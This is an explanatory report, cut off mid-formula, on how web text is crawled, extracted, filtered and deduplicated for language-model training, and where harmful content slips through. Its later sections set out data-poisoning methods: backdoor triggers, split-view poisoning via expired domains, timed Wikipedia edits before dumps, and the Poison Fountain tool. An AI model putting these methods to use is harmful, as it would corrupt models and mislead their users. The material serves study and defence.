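# The language-model training pipeline and where harmful content gets through

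## The stages of training and the ways they can fail

A large language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. To build one, developers collect text, mostly from the web, clean it, discard most of it, and split the rest into small units. They then train the model to predict each unit from the ones before it. A second, much smaller round of training teaches the model to answer questions.

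The companies behind the best-known chatbots publish little about their training data, so most of the public detail comes from open projects. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) released a training corpus called DCLM and the code that made it. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) did the same for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory. Both papers give counts for the main stages, so we can follow a single page through the pipeline.

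### One page through the pipeline

A page from a gardening forum might contain a long post on how to prune an apple tree, a row of menu links, an advertisement and a dozen replies, one of them abusive.

A crawler, a program that finds pages by following links, downloads the page and stores its HTML. Most open projects start from Common Crawl, a public archive of such downloads, instead of crawling the web themselves. Site owners can keep the crawler out with a file called robots.txt. Otherwise, Common Crawl stores pages without filtering them. Li and colleagues took everything in the archive from 2013 to 2022, about 200 billion documents, each the text of one web page.

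Next, text extraction converts the HTML to plain text, ideally removing menus and advertisements. It keeps the main post and may also keep the replies, including abusive ones. For DCLM, this step produced a pool of 240 trillion tokens, where a token is a word, part of a word or a few bytes.

The text then goes through filters, which are rules or classifiers that decide whether each piece stays in the corpus. A classifier is a model that scores a text for belonging to some class, such as "toxic" or "high-quality". Rules that take little compute run first. They drop documents that come from blocked web addresses, are very short or very long, repeat themselves, or are not in English. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) ran the DCLM filters on a random sample of the pool. The English filter alone kept 28.2% of the tokens, and the full set of rules kept 13%.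 Ettinger and colleagues started from a larger crawl, and this stage cut it from 252.6 billion documents to 38.8 billion.

The gardening page is in English and long enough, so it stays in the corpus. But the crawler has probably fetched it several times over the years, and other sites may have copied it. Deduplication removes the repeats. In Olmo 3, removing exact copies reduced the corpus from 38.7 billion documents to 12.8 billion. Removing near-copies left 9.8 billion, and a last pass, which cut repeated passages out of the remaining documents, left 9.7 billion.

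The two projects differ in their next step. Li and colleagues scored every remaining document with a quality classifier and kept the top 10%. That left about 3 billion documents and 3.8 trillion tokens, or 1.6% of the pool. Mohri and colleagues got 2.1% on their sample, probably because a small sample contains fewer duplicates. Ettinger and colleagues sorted documents by topic and quality, discarded the low scorers and repeated the best ones up to seven times. Such filters can raise a model's test scores for a given amount of computing, though Mohri and colleagues argue that the benefit disappears with enough computing. Repetition also means that a harmful document that scores well can appear in training more than once.

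The tokeniser then splits the page into tokens and replaces each with a number from a fixed vocabulary, which for DCLM has about 50,000 entries. The average document in the pool is about 1,200 tokens long. The software shuffles the documents and packs them into sequences of 2,048 tokens, with a marker between documents, so the pruning advice may end up in the same sequence as a court ruling or a recipe.

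### What the model learns from the page

In pretraining, the main training run, the model goes through these sequences and predicts each token from the ones before it. Suppose it has read "The capital of France is" and gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5. If the next token is indeed "Paris", the penalty is −log 0.5, or about 0.69 (with natural logarithms). Had the model given "Paris" a probability of 0.01, the penalty would have been 4.6. The loss is the average of these penalties over all $T$ tokens:

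$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the actual token at position $t$. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, to reduce $L$.

Random guessing over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives a loss of log 50,000, about 10.8. The best model that Mohri and colleagues trained on a small unfiltered sample of the web, with a billion parameters, reached 3.37. A model that gave the right token a probability of about 3.4% every time would have the same loss. This is better than it sounds, because many different words could follow most half-sentences.

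The loss formula has no term for truth or harm. Each token of the abusive reply under the gardening post contributes to the loss in the same way as each token of the pruning advice. Mohri and colleagues expect that a model trained on enough copies of "The capital of France is Copenhagen" would learn the wrong capital. Any preference for good text over bad has to come from the choice of corpus or from later training.

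The model as it stands after pretraining is the base model, and what it does is continue text. Give it the question "How do I prune an apple tree?" and it may answer, or it may produce three more questions, because forum pages often look like that. Fine-tuning, further training on smaller and carefully chosen data, makes it answer. Olmo 3 does this in three steps:

- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example conversations, again by predicting the next token.
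- Preference tuning uses pairs of answers to the same question, one accepted and one rejected, and makes the accepted kind more likely.
- Reinforcement learning has the model write its own answers and rewards the ones that score well.

Fine-tuning uses far less data than pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reuses the first two steps of the Olmo 3 fine-tuning recipe, lists 2.1 million example conversations and 150,000 preference pairs. The Olmo 3 pretraining mix draws on 3.87 billion documents and contains 5.93 trillion tokens. For the largest Olmo 3 model, training the base model took about 47 days and fine-tuning took about 9 days.

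The two phases are less distinct than their names suggest. Ettinger and colleagues end their base model's training with 100 billion tokens that include instructions and worked reasoning, so even the base model is trained on a good deal of question-and-answer text. Some fine-tuning data also comes from untrusted sources. About 300,000 of the 2.1 million conversations listed in *Alignment Pretraining* come from WildChat, a collection of chats between members of the public and ChatGPT.

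### Four kinds of unwanted text

"Harmful data" can refer to quite different kinds of data, and a filter that works on one may be useless on another.

Toxic text, such as insults, hate speech and threats, is the most familiar kind of harmful content. Its vocabulary often makes it recognizable, which is why word lists were an early remedy.

Dangerous knowledge is information that could help someone cause mass harm, for instance with a biological weapon. It can be accurate, polite and well written. Such a passage contains nothing for a toxicity classifier to detect, and a quality classifier trained to favour clear explanations might well score it highly.

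False claims are harder still, because a false sentence can look exactly like a true one. Mohri and colleagues made a small check of how common they are. They took questions from four subjects in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, searched Common Crawl for pages with matching keywords, and asked a language model whether each page supported or contradicted the correct answer. In medical genetics the average question had 2.80 supporting pages and 0.23 contradicting ones; in astronomy the figures were 2.03 and 0.14. Most of the pages did neither. These results are somewhat reassuring, but the web is probably at its most accurate on textbook subjects with rare keywords, so they are weak evidence about contested history or claims that somebody has an interest in spreading.

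In data poisoning, someone publishes text in the hope that it will end up in a training corpus and change what the model does. The aim may be a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase. A planted document need not be rude, dangerous or even false, because the harm lies in the link the model learns between the trigger and the behaviour. Experiments suggest that an attacker needs surprisingly few documents to create that link.

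Developers have mostly aimed at the first kind. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, reviewed 55 technical reports on English language models and sorted the methods for reducing harm into eight families, among them word lists, blocklists of web addresses, toxicity classifiers and human review. For ten of the models, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, they found no mention of any such method. The developers of those models may have used some, but outsiders cannot check. When Stranisci and Hardmeier ran seven of the published filters on the same web pages, the filters removed noticeably different content, so the choice of filter affects which harms get through.

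DCLM shows how limited this filtering can be. Its only filter aimed at harmful content checks the web address, dropping pages from listed domains and pages whose address contains a listed word. The abusive reply on the gardening forum would pass, because the forum has a harmless address and the filter never examines the text. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their lists "may still let in content that is harmful".

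### Three kinds of failure, and how to count them

That abusive reply is a false negative, harmful text that a filter lets through. The opposite failure is a false positive, harmless text that a filter removes. False positives also do harm, and they affect some groups more than others. One of the word lists that Stranisci and Hardmeier tested removed 4.2% of the sentences that mentioned Western women and 2.3% of those that mentioned Western men. The third failure is deliberately planted text. It usually shows up as a false negative too, but it needs its own category because whoever plants it can adapt to the filters. The DCLM filters are public, so anyone can find out in advance what they let through, though an ordinary abusive commenter has no reason to.

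Recall and precision measure how well a filter works on text that nobody has adapted to evade it. Recall is the share of harmful text that the filter catches, and precision is the share of removed text that is harmful. If the filter is a classifier, both depend on the threshold, the score above which developers act on a document, for example by removing it. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful text but also removes more harmless text.

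Li and colleagues also ran into this trade-off when trying to remove test questions that had leaked into their corpus. To miss fewer of them, they matched only the last sentence of each question instead of the whole question. This improved recall, but they found on inspection that the method still flagged many pages wrongly.

With harmful text the trade-off is worse, because harmful text is rare. Suppose a corpus has 1,000,000 documents and 1,000 of them are harmful. A filter has a recall of 90%, and it wrongly flags 1% of the harmless documents. Both figures sound respectable. (All the numbers in this example are invented, to make the arithmetic easy.)

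| | Removed | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

The filter misses 100 harmful documents and removes 9,990 harmless ones. Its precision is about 8%, because only 900 of the 10,890 documents it removes are harmful.

The cause is the base rate, the share of documents that are harmful to begin with. If $b$ is the base rate, $r$ the recall and $f$ the share of harmless text that the filter flags, then

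$$\text{precision} = \frac{rb}{rb + f(1-b)}$$

If half the documents were harmful, the same filter would have a precision of 99%. Researchers often test classifiers on collections with roughly that proportion of harmful documents, because it is hard to gather enough harmful examples any other way. Precision measured on such a collection is almost useless for predicting precision on the open web.

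Developers could raise the threshold. If this cut the share of harmless documents wrongly flagged to 0.1% and recall to 70%, precision would rise to 41%, since the filter would remove 700 harmful documents and 999 harmless ones. But the number of misses would triple, from 100 to 300. That is probably a good trade for mild rudeness. For instructions that could help someone make a weapon, a developer might accept losing many harmless pages to avoid a few misses.

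Real corpora are far larger than a million documents. At a billion documents, with the same rates and the original threshold, the filter misses 100,000 harmful documents and removes almost ten million harmless ones. The harmful share of the corpus still drops by a factor of ten, from 0.1% to 0.01%. This is a gain for toxic language, because a model presumably picks up habits in rough proportion to how often they appear in its training data. It helps much less when a small absolute number of documents can do the damage, as with planted triggers or a single clear set of dangerous instructions.

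Which 100,000 documents the filter misses also matters. Recall is an average, so a filter with 90% recall could catch every crude insult and none of the carefully worded ones. Adding a second filter with the same recall would cut the misses to 10,000 only if the two made their mistakes independently. Two filters that both look for offensive words will tend to miss the same documents.

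## Collecting web pages and extracting their text

The first selection happens when a crawler chooses which pages to fetch, before any filter runs. The crawler finds addresses by following links and soon has far more than it can visit, so it needs a rule for choosing among them.

### How a crawler chooses pages

Common Crawl publishes a new crawl about once a month, usually with more than two billion pages. Its crawler, CCBot, prioritizes sites with a high harmonic centrality, a measure of how closely a site is linked to the rest of the web. A site's score is the sum of $1/d$ over all other sites, where $d$ is the number of links on the shortest path between the two sites. If ten sites are one link away from a gardening forum and a hundred more are two links away, together they add 10 + 50 = 60 to the forum's score. A site unconnected to the rest of the web scores zero.

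Nagel (2022) explained in *Questions about using Common Crawl for another Hugging Face project* how Common Crawl updates its list of addresses. New addresses come from the previous crawl, from a small side crawl run just before the main one, and from sitemaps, which are files where site owners list their own pages. Common Crawl combines the ranking with a random factor and limits how many addresses it keeps for each site based on the site's centrality. It removes addresses that have not turned up for 13 months.

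These rules don't depend on a page's content, so a well-linked forum full of abuse can make up a large share of the crawl while a careful but obscure site contributes few pages or none. The rules also make a new domain a poor place to plant text, since nothing links to it. An established site with a public comment box is a better place, and *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) found comment platforms on 3.4% of a sample of crawled pages.

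### Sites that refuse

Site owners also shape the sample, usually through robots.txt, where two lines are enough to exclude CCBot from a whole site:

```
User-agent: CCBot
Disallow: /
```

Crawler operators can choose whether to follow these lines, and the large ones mostly seem to. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) cites a test by Liu and colleagues in which the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl followed the rules. But according to *terms.txt* (2026), Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, reported in August 2025 that the AI search company Perplexity had used undeclared names and changing networks to fetch pages from sites that disallowed its crawler.

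Website owners who do not want to rely on crawlers voluntarily obeying robots.txt can have a company like Cloudflare refuse the connection. More than a million Cloudflare customers had chosen to block AI crawlers by July 2025, according to *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). These blocks do not appear in robots.txt, so studies that only examine those files undercount refusals.

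Restrictions on AI crawlers spread quickly once chatbots became popular. An audit by Longpre and colleagues (summarised in *terms.txt*) examined 14,000 domains that supplied text to three open corpora. In April 2023, almost none of the text came from sites that restricted AI crawlers. A year later, restrictions covered more than 5% of all tokens and more than a quarter of the tokens from the most actively maintained domains.

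*Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) gives the most detailed recent count, covering the opt-out signals of 3.4 million Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German sites in October 2026. Only 0.70% of the German sites and 3.82% of the Czech ones opted out of AI training, with the other countries in between. But sites on a list of the world's most popular ones opted out 3.6 to 13 times as often as the rest. This higher rate fits two other counts of popular sites. A 2025 study that Lawenda cites found that 10.6% of the top million sites fully blocked OpenAI's crawler, and *What Is CCBot?*, a page from Dark Visitors, a company that sells blocking tools, puts the share of the top thousand that block CCBot at 22%.

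Often the site's owner did not make the decision to opt out of AI training. In the Czech Republic, a single template from the online-shop platform Shoptet accounts for 78% of the opt-outs. Between August and September 2026, Shoptet added a line to its shops' robots.txt files that allows search but not AI training. Owners have to change a setting to remove it. The line does not forbid crawling, so the shops' pages can still enter Common Crawl's archive, and each developer who uses the archive must decide whether to remove them.

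Lawenda also found that counting opt-outs among sites in Common Crawl gives too low a figure. He drew 10,000 domains at random from the Slovak registry. Of the working sites that appeared in recent Common Crawl data, 2.94% opted out, compared with 4.78% of those that did not. Most of the gap came from sites that are missing from the archive because they block CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler.

For harmful content, which sites block AI crawlers matters more than how many do. According to a 2026 study that Lawenda cites, 60.0% of reputable news sites with a robots.txt file disallow at least one AI crawler, against 9.1% of misinformation sites. If developers respect those rules, the news that remains in the crawl is on average less reliable than the news on the web. Common Crawl, however, points to a 2025 conference paper which found that leaving out sites that had opted out made almost no difference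 to a model's general knowledge. Both findings can be true. Thousands of pages give the capital of France, so a model can still learn it when some of them are missing, but only a few newspapers may have covered a local election properly.

### What the crawler stores

CCBot stores the server's full response for each page, including the HTML, in WARC, a standard file format for web archives. Nobody can alter a WARC file once Common Crawl has written it, so everyone who builds a corpus from the same crawl starts from the same bytes. Common Crawl also publishes two smaller versions: WAT files, which hold metadata such as links, and WET files, which hold plain text extracted from the HTML.

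On many sites, the server sends nearly empty HTML, and a script in the browser then fetches the article or the comments. A static crawl stores only the HTML the server sends, so it misses this text. A crawl that runs scripts loads each page in a browser, waits for the content to appear and stores the result, which takes far more time and computation per page.

Siteline's *Common Crawl*, an entry in a commercial directory of crawlers, describes Common Crawl's CCBot as a static crawler, meaning that it doesn't run the scripts on a page. Zhang and colleagues found one site that builds its content in the browser, and Common Crawl had stored its page without that content. An abusive comment thread that loads by script will also be missing from the archive. Companies whose own crawlers run scripts will therefore collect text that researchers who study Common Crawl never see.

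### From HTML to plain text

Here is a shortened version of the gardening page, invented for the example:

```html
<nav>Home | Forum | Shop</nav>
<article>
  <h1>Pruning an apple tree</h1>
  <p>Prune in winter, while the tree is dormant.</p>
  <table>
    <tr><td>Young tree</td><td>Light cuts</td></tr>
    <tr><td>Old tree</td><td>Remove dead wood</td></tr>
  </table>
  <img src="cut.jpg">
</article>
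<section class="comments">
  <p>Only an idiot prunes in winter.</p>
</section>
<div id="more-replies"></div>
<script src="load-replies.js"></script>
<footer>Contact | Privacy</footer>
```

Resiliparse, the program used for DCLM, and Trafilatura, used for a large open corpus called FineWeb, both try to find the main text. They read the HTML as a tree of nested elements. Then they discard elements whose tag or name suggests page furniture, such as "nav" or "footer", and blocks that consist mostly of links. What remains becomes plain text. C4, an older corpus from Google, used text from the whole page instead. The results would look roughly like this:

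| Part of the page | Main-text extractor | Whole-page text |
|---|---|---|
| Menu and footer | Lost | Kept |
| Heading and advice | Kept | Kept |
| Table | Words kept, rows and columns often lost | Words kept, rows and columns often lost |
| Photograph | Lost | Lost |
| Abusive reply | Depends on the settings | Kept |
| Replies loaded by script | Never in the HTML | Never in the HTML |

The row for the abusive reply matters most. Both programs have a setting for comments, so choosing to exclude them across billions of pages can remove a great many insults before any toxicity filter runs, but it also removes replies that correct a mistake in the post. The page's table matters less, but if its cells run together, a model may be unable to match each piece of advice to its tree.

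Extraction also affects which pages the later filters remove. Zhang and colleagues filled web pages with meaningless generated text and ran them through copies of the FineWeb and C4 pipelines, neither of which removed pages for being meaningless. With 5 links on each page, 91.9% of the pages survived FineWeb and 49.2% survived C4. With 60 links, C4's survival rate fell to 28.6%, but FineWeb's stayed the same because its text extractor, Trafilatura, had already removed the list of links as navigation.

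### Text from elsewhere

Developers add other sources to the crawl:

- Code comes mainly from public repositories on sites such as GitHub, where anyone can open an account and upload files.
- Books include works out of copyright and, in some corpora, newer ones whose legal status is in dispute.
- Licensed text comes from publishers and forum operators under contract. The contents are rarely public, so outsiders can say little about their quality.
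- Wikipedia comes as a dump, a copy of the whole encyclopedia that its operators release on a schedule, because they do not allow crawlers to copy the live site.

Wikipedia's share of the training text varies widely. It supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, an influential early language model, but 1.5% of the Pile, a later open corpus.

### Two attacks on the timing of collection

Those last figures come from *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023), which describes two ways an attacker could be sure of getting material into a dataset. Both depend on the delay between one person viewing a page and another viewing it.

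Carlini and colleagues called the first attack split-view poisoning. Some datasets contain only a list of web addresses, and each user downloads the content separately. Most of the datasets they studied pair an image's address with a caption. Owners rent their domain names, and when one stops paying, someone else can take over the name. The new owner then controls what every later user of the list downloads from that domain, even though the person who compiled the list saw something harmless there.

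Carlini and colleagues checked ten datasets for expired domains and looked up the prices of those for sale. For about $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of the 408 million images listed in LAION-400M, or roughly 40,000 images. Older datasets were more exposed because more of their domains had expired, but even COYO-700M, which was released during the study, had 0.1% of its images on domains that together cost less than $1,000. To find out whether people still downloaded the datasets, the researchers bought some of the domains and logged the requests. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

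They then tested on their own copy of the data whether changing such a small share could affect a model. Replacing 1,000 images, 0.00025% of LAION-400M, made a model misclassify a chosen image in 60% of attempts. With the same number of images, they could make a safety filter mark a chosen harmless image as indecent more than 90% of the time. They looked for signs that anyone had already carried out the attack and found none.

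Text corpora built from WARC files do not have this weakness, because every user gets the copy the crawler made. Someone who buys a lapsed domain can still put false text into future crawls but cannot change the old ones.

The second attack, frontrunning, does affect text. Volunteers usually undo vandalism on Wikipedia quickly, but if a dump copies an article before they do, the false version stays in that dump permanently. The copying process started on fixed days of the month and worked through the articles in order at a steady speed, so Carlini and colleagues could use old dumps to predict when it would reach a given article. Most of their predictions were accurate to within about 30 minutes, and about 32% of reversions took more than an hour.

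From these two figures, the researchers estimated that well-timed edits could have reached at least 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles in a dump. Most of the 35 other languages they examined were easier targets, with estimates as high as 25.3%. The estimates cover only how often the timing would work, and the researchers made no edits themselves. Wikipedia's bans and limits on rapid editing would stop anyone who tried this on thousands of articles, but targeting a handful of neglected articles would be much easier.

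### Which fixes have been adopted

Carlini and colleagues proposed checksums as a defense against split-view poisoning. The compiler of a list computes a short string from the bytes of each image and publishes it with the address. A user who downloads the image computes the string again and discards the image if the two strings differ. Six of the datasets, including LAION-400M, now come with checksums, and the researchers gave the most widely used download program an option to check them. Three datasets released after the first version of the paper came without checksums.

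One reason for the slow uptake may be that a strict check rejects images that have only been resized or recompressed, which sites often do. Of the 3.3 million images in one older dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million had exactly the same bytes as before. A strict check would therefore have thrown away more than half of the images still online.

For the dumps, one proposal was to copy the articles in random order. An attacker could then no longer predict the moment and would have to keep a false edit in place for the whole process. If volunteers take a time $\Delta$ on average to remove vandalism and the copying takes a time $T$, the share of articles protected from a single edit is about

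$$1 - \frac{\Delta}{T} = 1 - \frac{2.5\ \text{hours}}{24\ \text{hours}} \approx 90\%$$

An attacker who keeps restoring the edit would do better than this. The other proposal was to hold each copy back for a day and apply any corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. In the researchers' data, waiting five minutes would catch about half of the vandalism that editors eventually revert, and waiting a day would catch 90%. They report that Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the problem, but not that it adopted either fix.

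### Poison Fountain and other protests

Some website owners go beyond blocking crawlers and serve them text meant to be useless or harmful to them. Nepenthes, released in January 2025, is a tarpit that wastes a crawler's time by leading it through an endless maze of generated pages. Poison Fountain, which became publicly known in January 2026, is a web service that produces text and code with deliberate errors, which site owners can serve to unwanted crawlers. Futurism described the project's goal as sabotaging AI models and relayed a claim from a source of The Register, a technology news site, that the project's members work for major US AI companies.

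Zhang and colleagues read the 306 threads in the project's Reddit forum and found that 39.5% contained claims that the project works and 16.3% contained doubts. They also checked several of the claims, with mixed results.

Three annotators examined 322 samples of the output and found at least one false statement, misused function or piece of broken logic in 68.0% of them. The published filtering pipeline of StarCoder2, a model for writing code, kept 93.6% of the Poison Fountain code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. Of the Poison Fountain prose, the C4 pipeline kept 50.8%, FineWeb's kept 13.0% and DCLM's kept 0.1%. None of the pipelines removed any code or prose for being wrong. Asking a language model to look for the errors may not help much. The six models that Zhang and colleagues tried agreed only weakly to moderately with the human verdicts, scoring between 0.16 and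 0.57 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Very little of this material seems to reach a public archive, though. In six monthly crawls from January to June 2026, Common Crawl stored 14 documents from the Poison Fountain feed and 495 from a Nepenthes maze, out of billions of pages. These documents all came from sites run by the tools' developers. One independent Poison Fountain site that Zhang and colleagues checked had no record in Common Crawl. They also searched more than 443 million FineWeb documents from two crawls and found one page from the maze. The companies' own crawlers may have collected more, but the companies do not publish what they fetch. StarCoder2 takes its data from repositories, so someone would also have to upload the code there, and a tool that does this automatically already exists.

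Some of the protest tools are designed to affect only crawlers that ignore robots.txt. *Discourse Poison Fountain*, a plugin for web forums, adds hidden links to the poisoned pages, but by default it also adds a robots.txt rule that bars crawlers from those pages. Crawlers that obey robots.txt, such as CCBot, never fetch the poisoned text.

Nobody has yet shown that Poison Fountain has made a trained model worse. Zhang and colleagues did not train one on its output. AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) reports that a related group on Reddit once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to repeat a false story that Donald Trump had died of rabies, but a search summary can pick up a false page without any training. In the experiments where a small number of documents changed a model, those documents all taught it the same thing. Poison Fountain generates a new text for every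 request, each with different mistakes, so a model is less likely to learn any one of them. To lower a model's general accuracy, the project would probably need to place far more documents in Common Crawl than it has so far.

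## Filters for language, form and quality

Most open pipelines start with similar rules that need little compute. Many of these rules come from Gopher, a language model DeepMind described in 2021. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) calls Gopher's rules standard across modern pipelines.

### Rules for addresses, language and form

For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues counted how many documents each rule removed. The rules ran in this order:

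| Rule | What it removes | Share of all documents |
|---|---|---|
| Address | Pages with a banned word or part of a word in the address | 0.9% |
| Length | Very short and very long pages | 40.4% |
| Symbols | Pages with too few letters and digits | 22.1% |
| Repetition | Pages that repeat themselves a lot | 12.5% |
| Line clean-up | Pages with little left once stock phrases such as "items in cart" are gone | 2.8% |
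| Language | Pages that do not seem to be in English | 2.4% |
| Sentences | Pages with fewer than five sentences or many odd ones | 3.7% |

The whole run cost about $11,300 in rented computing, less than five cents per million documents.

Only the rule that filters by web address relates to harm, and it removes the least. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023), which describes an influential corpus, gives a breakdown by category of one address blocklist that was originally meant for universities. Of its 4.6 million addresses, about 4.5 million belong to adult sites, 42,445 to phishing or malware sites, and 390 to sites in the hate and racism category.

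The RefinedWeb team tried the blocklist on 832 million pages, and it matched 0.73% of them. They then inspected every address with more than 4,000 matches and took the harmless sites off the list, including pop-culture news sites and blogging platforms. There were fewer than 100 of these sites, but they accounted for a large part of what the list had blocked. Unblocking a blogging platform lets in all its blogs, including harmful ones, because the list can only block or allow a whole site.

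Olmo 3's language rule uses a small classifier to score each page for being English and keeps pages that score at least 0.65. The rule removed only 2.4% of the documents, whereas the English filter that Mohri and colleagues ran on its own discarded 71.8% of the tokens in their sample. The order of the rules probably explains most of the difference. Ettinger and colleagues ran Olmo 3's language filter late to save computing time, and by then rules designed for English had presumably removed most of the non-English pages.

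The stop-word rule requires a page to contain at least two occurrences of very common English words, from a list of eight that includes "the", "of" and "with". A list of product codes fails this test, and so does a string of insults with no grammar. The repetition rule drops a page if too many of its lines, paragraphs or short runs of words are duplicates. Both rules let through an abusive reply written in ordinary sentences.

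Some rules remove individual lines. C4 dropped lines that did not end in a punctuation mark (Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues, 2026, *TBDFILTERING*). It also dropped lines containing the word "Javascript", because so many pages carried a warning to turn JavaScript on (*A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models*, 2024). These rules can remove the most important lines of a programming tutorial, and they remove more text from people who write forum posts without full stops than from journalists.

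Rules also need adapting to each language. Gold, Schwirjow and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Device*, built a German corpus and had to change the limits on word length, replace the stop words and translate the keywords. Their filters reduced 4.83 trillion words to 0.94 trillion.

The rules do seem to make small models better. Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2026), in *FLUX*, trained models with 530 million parameters on differently filtered text from the same crawl. With only the address and language rules, 42.4 billion tokens remained after deduplication, and the model averaged 41.76 on a set of benchmarks. Adding the usual document rules and a list of bad words cut the text to 23.4 billion tokens and raised the score to 44.24. Their own pipeline, which more often deletes a bad line and keeps the rest of the page, kept 27.2 billion tokens and scored 45.45. (FLUX is a company's preprint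 about its own product, so the last comparison needs independent confirmation.)

Gold and colleagues trained a model on text that their document rules had rejected. It did worse than a model trained on the text that passed, but it still learned something.

### How a quality classifier scores a page

A dull advertisement written in full sentences can pass the same rules about form as a good explanation, so developers use a quality classifier to separate them. They most often build it with fastText, a program that classifies text using little computation.

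FastText turns each word, and each pair of neighbouring words, into a vector, which is a list of perhaps 100 numbers. It averages the vectors of all the words and pairs on a page and converts the average into a score between 0 and 1. With two classes, we can write the calculation as

$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w \cdot v_i \qquad\qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

Here $v_i$ is the vector of the $i$-th word or pair, $n$ is the number of words and pairs, and $w$ is a vector that represents the difference between the classes. Training adjusts these vectors until $p$ is high for the positive examples and low for the negative ones. The product $w \cdot v_i$ is a number, the contribution of one word or pair.

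Take the sentence "Prune in winter", with invented contributions:

| Word or pair | Contribution |
|---|---|
| prune | 1.0 |
| in | 0.0 |
| winter | 0.5 |
| prune in | 1.5 |
| in winter | 2.0 |
| Average ($s$) | 1.0 |

The score is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 0.73.

Each word or pair contributes the same amount wherever it appears, so a fastText score doesn't depend on how a sentence fits into an argument. A page that recommends a treatment and a page that warns against it can get nearly the same score if they use similar phrases. A single word also has little effect on the score of a long page. A page of 500 words has about 1,000 words and pairs, so an insult with a contribution of −5 would lower $s$ by only 0.005.

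fastText does not take context into account, but it is fast. Gowtham and colleagues needed 30 minutes to classify 100 billion tokens with it, compared with 21.5 hours with a version of BERT, which does use context.

### What counts as quality

The scores depend on which examples the developers label as good. For DCLM, Li and colleagues trained fastText on about 400,000 documents, half of them positive. The positive examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions with answers, and from popular posts on ExplainLikeImFive, a Reddit forum for simple explanations. The negative examples were a random sample of web pages that had passed the rules. Ettinger and colleagues added two collections of chatbot conversations to the positive examples.

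A high score therefore means a page looks more like a helpful answer than an average web page does. Nobody checked whether the negative examples were bad, and many were probably fine. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) reports odd scores from a classifier trained this way and suggests they arise because news articles are common among the negative examples and nearly absent from the positive ones.

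Li and colleagues chose their classifier's positive examples by how well the resulting models performed. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 41.0 across 22 tasks when the positive examples were instructions and Reddit explanations, but 35.7 when they came from Wikipedia. Keeping the top 10% of documents worked better than keeping 15% or 20%. They also found that human judgments of quality helped little in choosing training data. In this line of work, "quality" more or less means whatever raises benchmark scores. Gowtham and colleagues made this explicit by training a second classifier to recognize pages that resemble the practice questions for nine benchmarks.

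The score is useful for ranking pages but is a weak measure of any single page. According to Gowtham and colleagues, the cut-off in DCLM is about 0.018, so a page can enter the corpus even if the classifier assigns it less than a 2% chance of being a positive example.

### Distilling a language model's ratings

FineWeb-Edu, a subset of the FineWeb corpus, instead relies on a large language model's judgments of quality. Running the model on every web page would have cost too much, so the developers used it to rate a small sample and trained a cheaper classifier to imitate its ratings, a form of distillation.

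*The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes how Llama 3, a language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, rated 460,000 random pages for educational quality on a scale from 0 to 5. FineWeb's developers then trained a classifier on those ratings and ran it on all 15 trillion tokens of the dataset. This took 6,000 hours of computing on H100s, a type of chip made for AI. *Ultra-FineWeb* (2025) estimates that fastText could process the same amount in 1,000 hours on a machine with 80 ordinary processors.

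FineWeb-Edu contains 1.3 trillion tokens, about 9% of FineWeb. A model trained on it needed almost ten times fewer tokens to match the final MMLU score of a model trained on Matrix, another open corpus.

Gold and colleagues repeated the procedure in German. Their classifier converts each page into an embedding, a vector that represents the whole text, and predicts the rating as a weighted sum of the vector's numbers. It scored 53% of the corpus between 0 and 1. Models trained on pages that scored at least 2 did better than models trained on everything that passed the rules, but raising the minimum to 3 brought no further gain.

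Busa-Fekete and colleagues group pages with similar embeddings and have a language model rate a few pages from each group, instead of using the imitating classifier. They keep the whole group if nearly all of the rated pages are good, discard it if nearly all are bad, and split it and try again if the ratings are mixed. Most pages are kept or discarded with their group without being rated, so a harmful page in a group of good ones on the same subject would probably stay.

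### Why a quality score does not measure harm

None of these classifiers was trained on examples labelled as harmful. A careful explanation of how to commit fraud uses most of the same words and phrases as one of how to avoid it, and both look like the answers in DCLM's positive examples. Llama 3 may have rated some offensive pages low, but its task was to judge how educational they were.

Low scores don't indicate harm either. Gold and colleagues looked at German pages that scored below 2 and found many advertisements, index pages and logs of social-media activity, which they describe as "not necessarily harmful". DCLM's positive examples include some forum posts, so a post that explains how to prune a tree may score well, while jokes and arguments probably score poorly. Writing in dialect probably scores poorly too, because its spellings and phrases are rare among the positive examples,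 though this is inferred from how fastText works, not measured.

A quality filter still removes a lot of harmful text, because it removes most text of any kind. What happens to the harmful share of the corpus is a separate matter. If $b$ is that share before filtering, $h$ the fraction of harmful documents that the filter keeps and $k$ the fraction of all documents that it keeps, the share afterwards is

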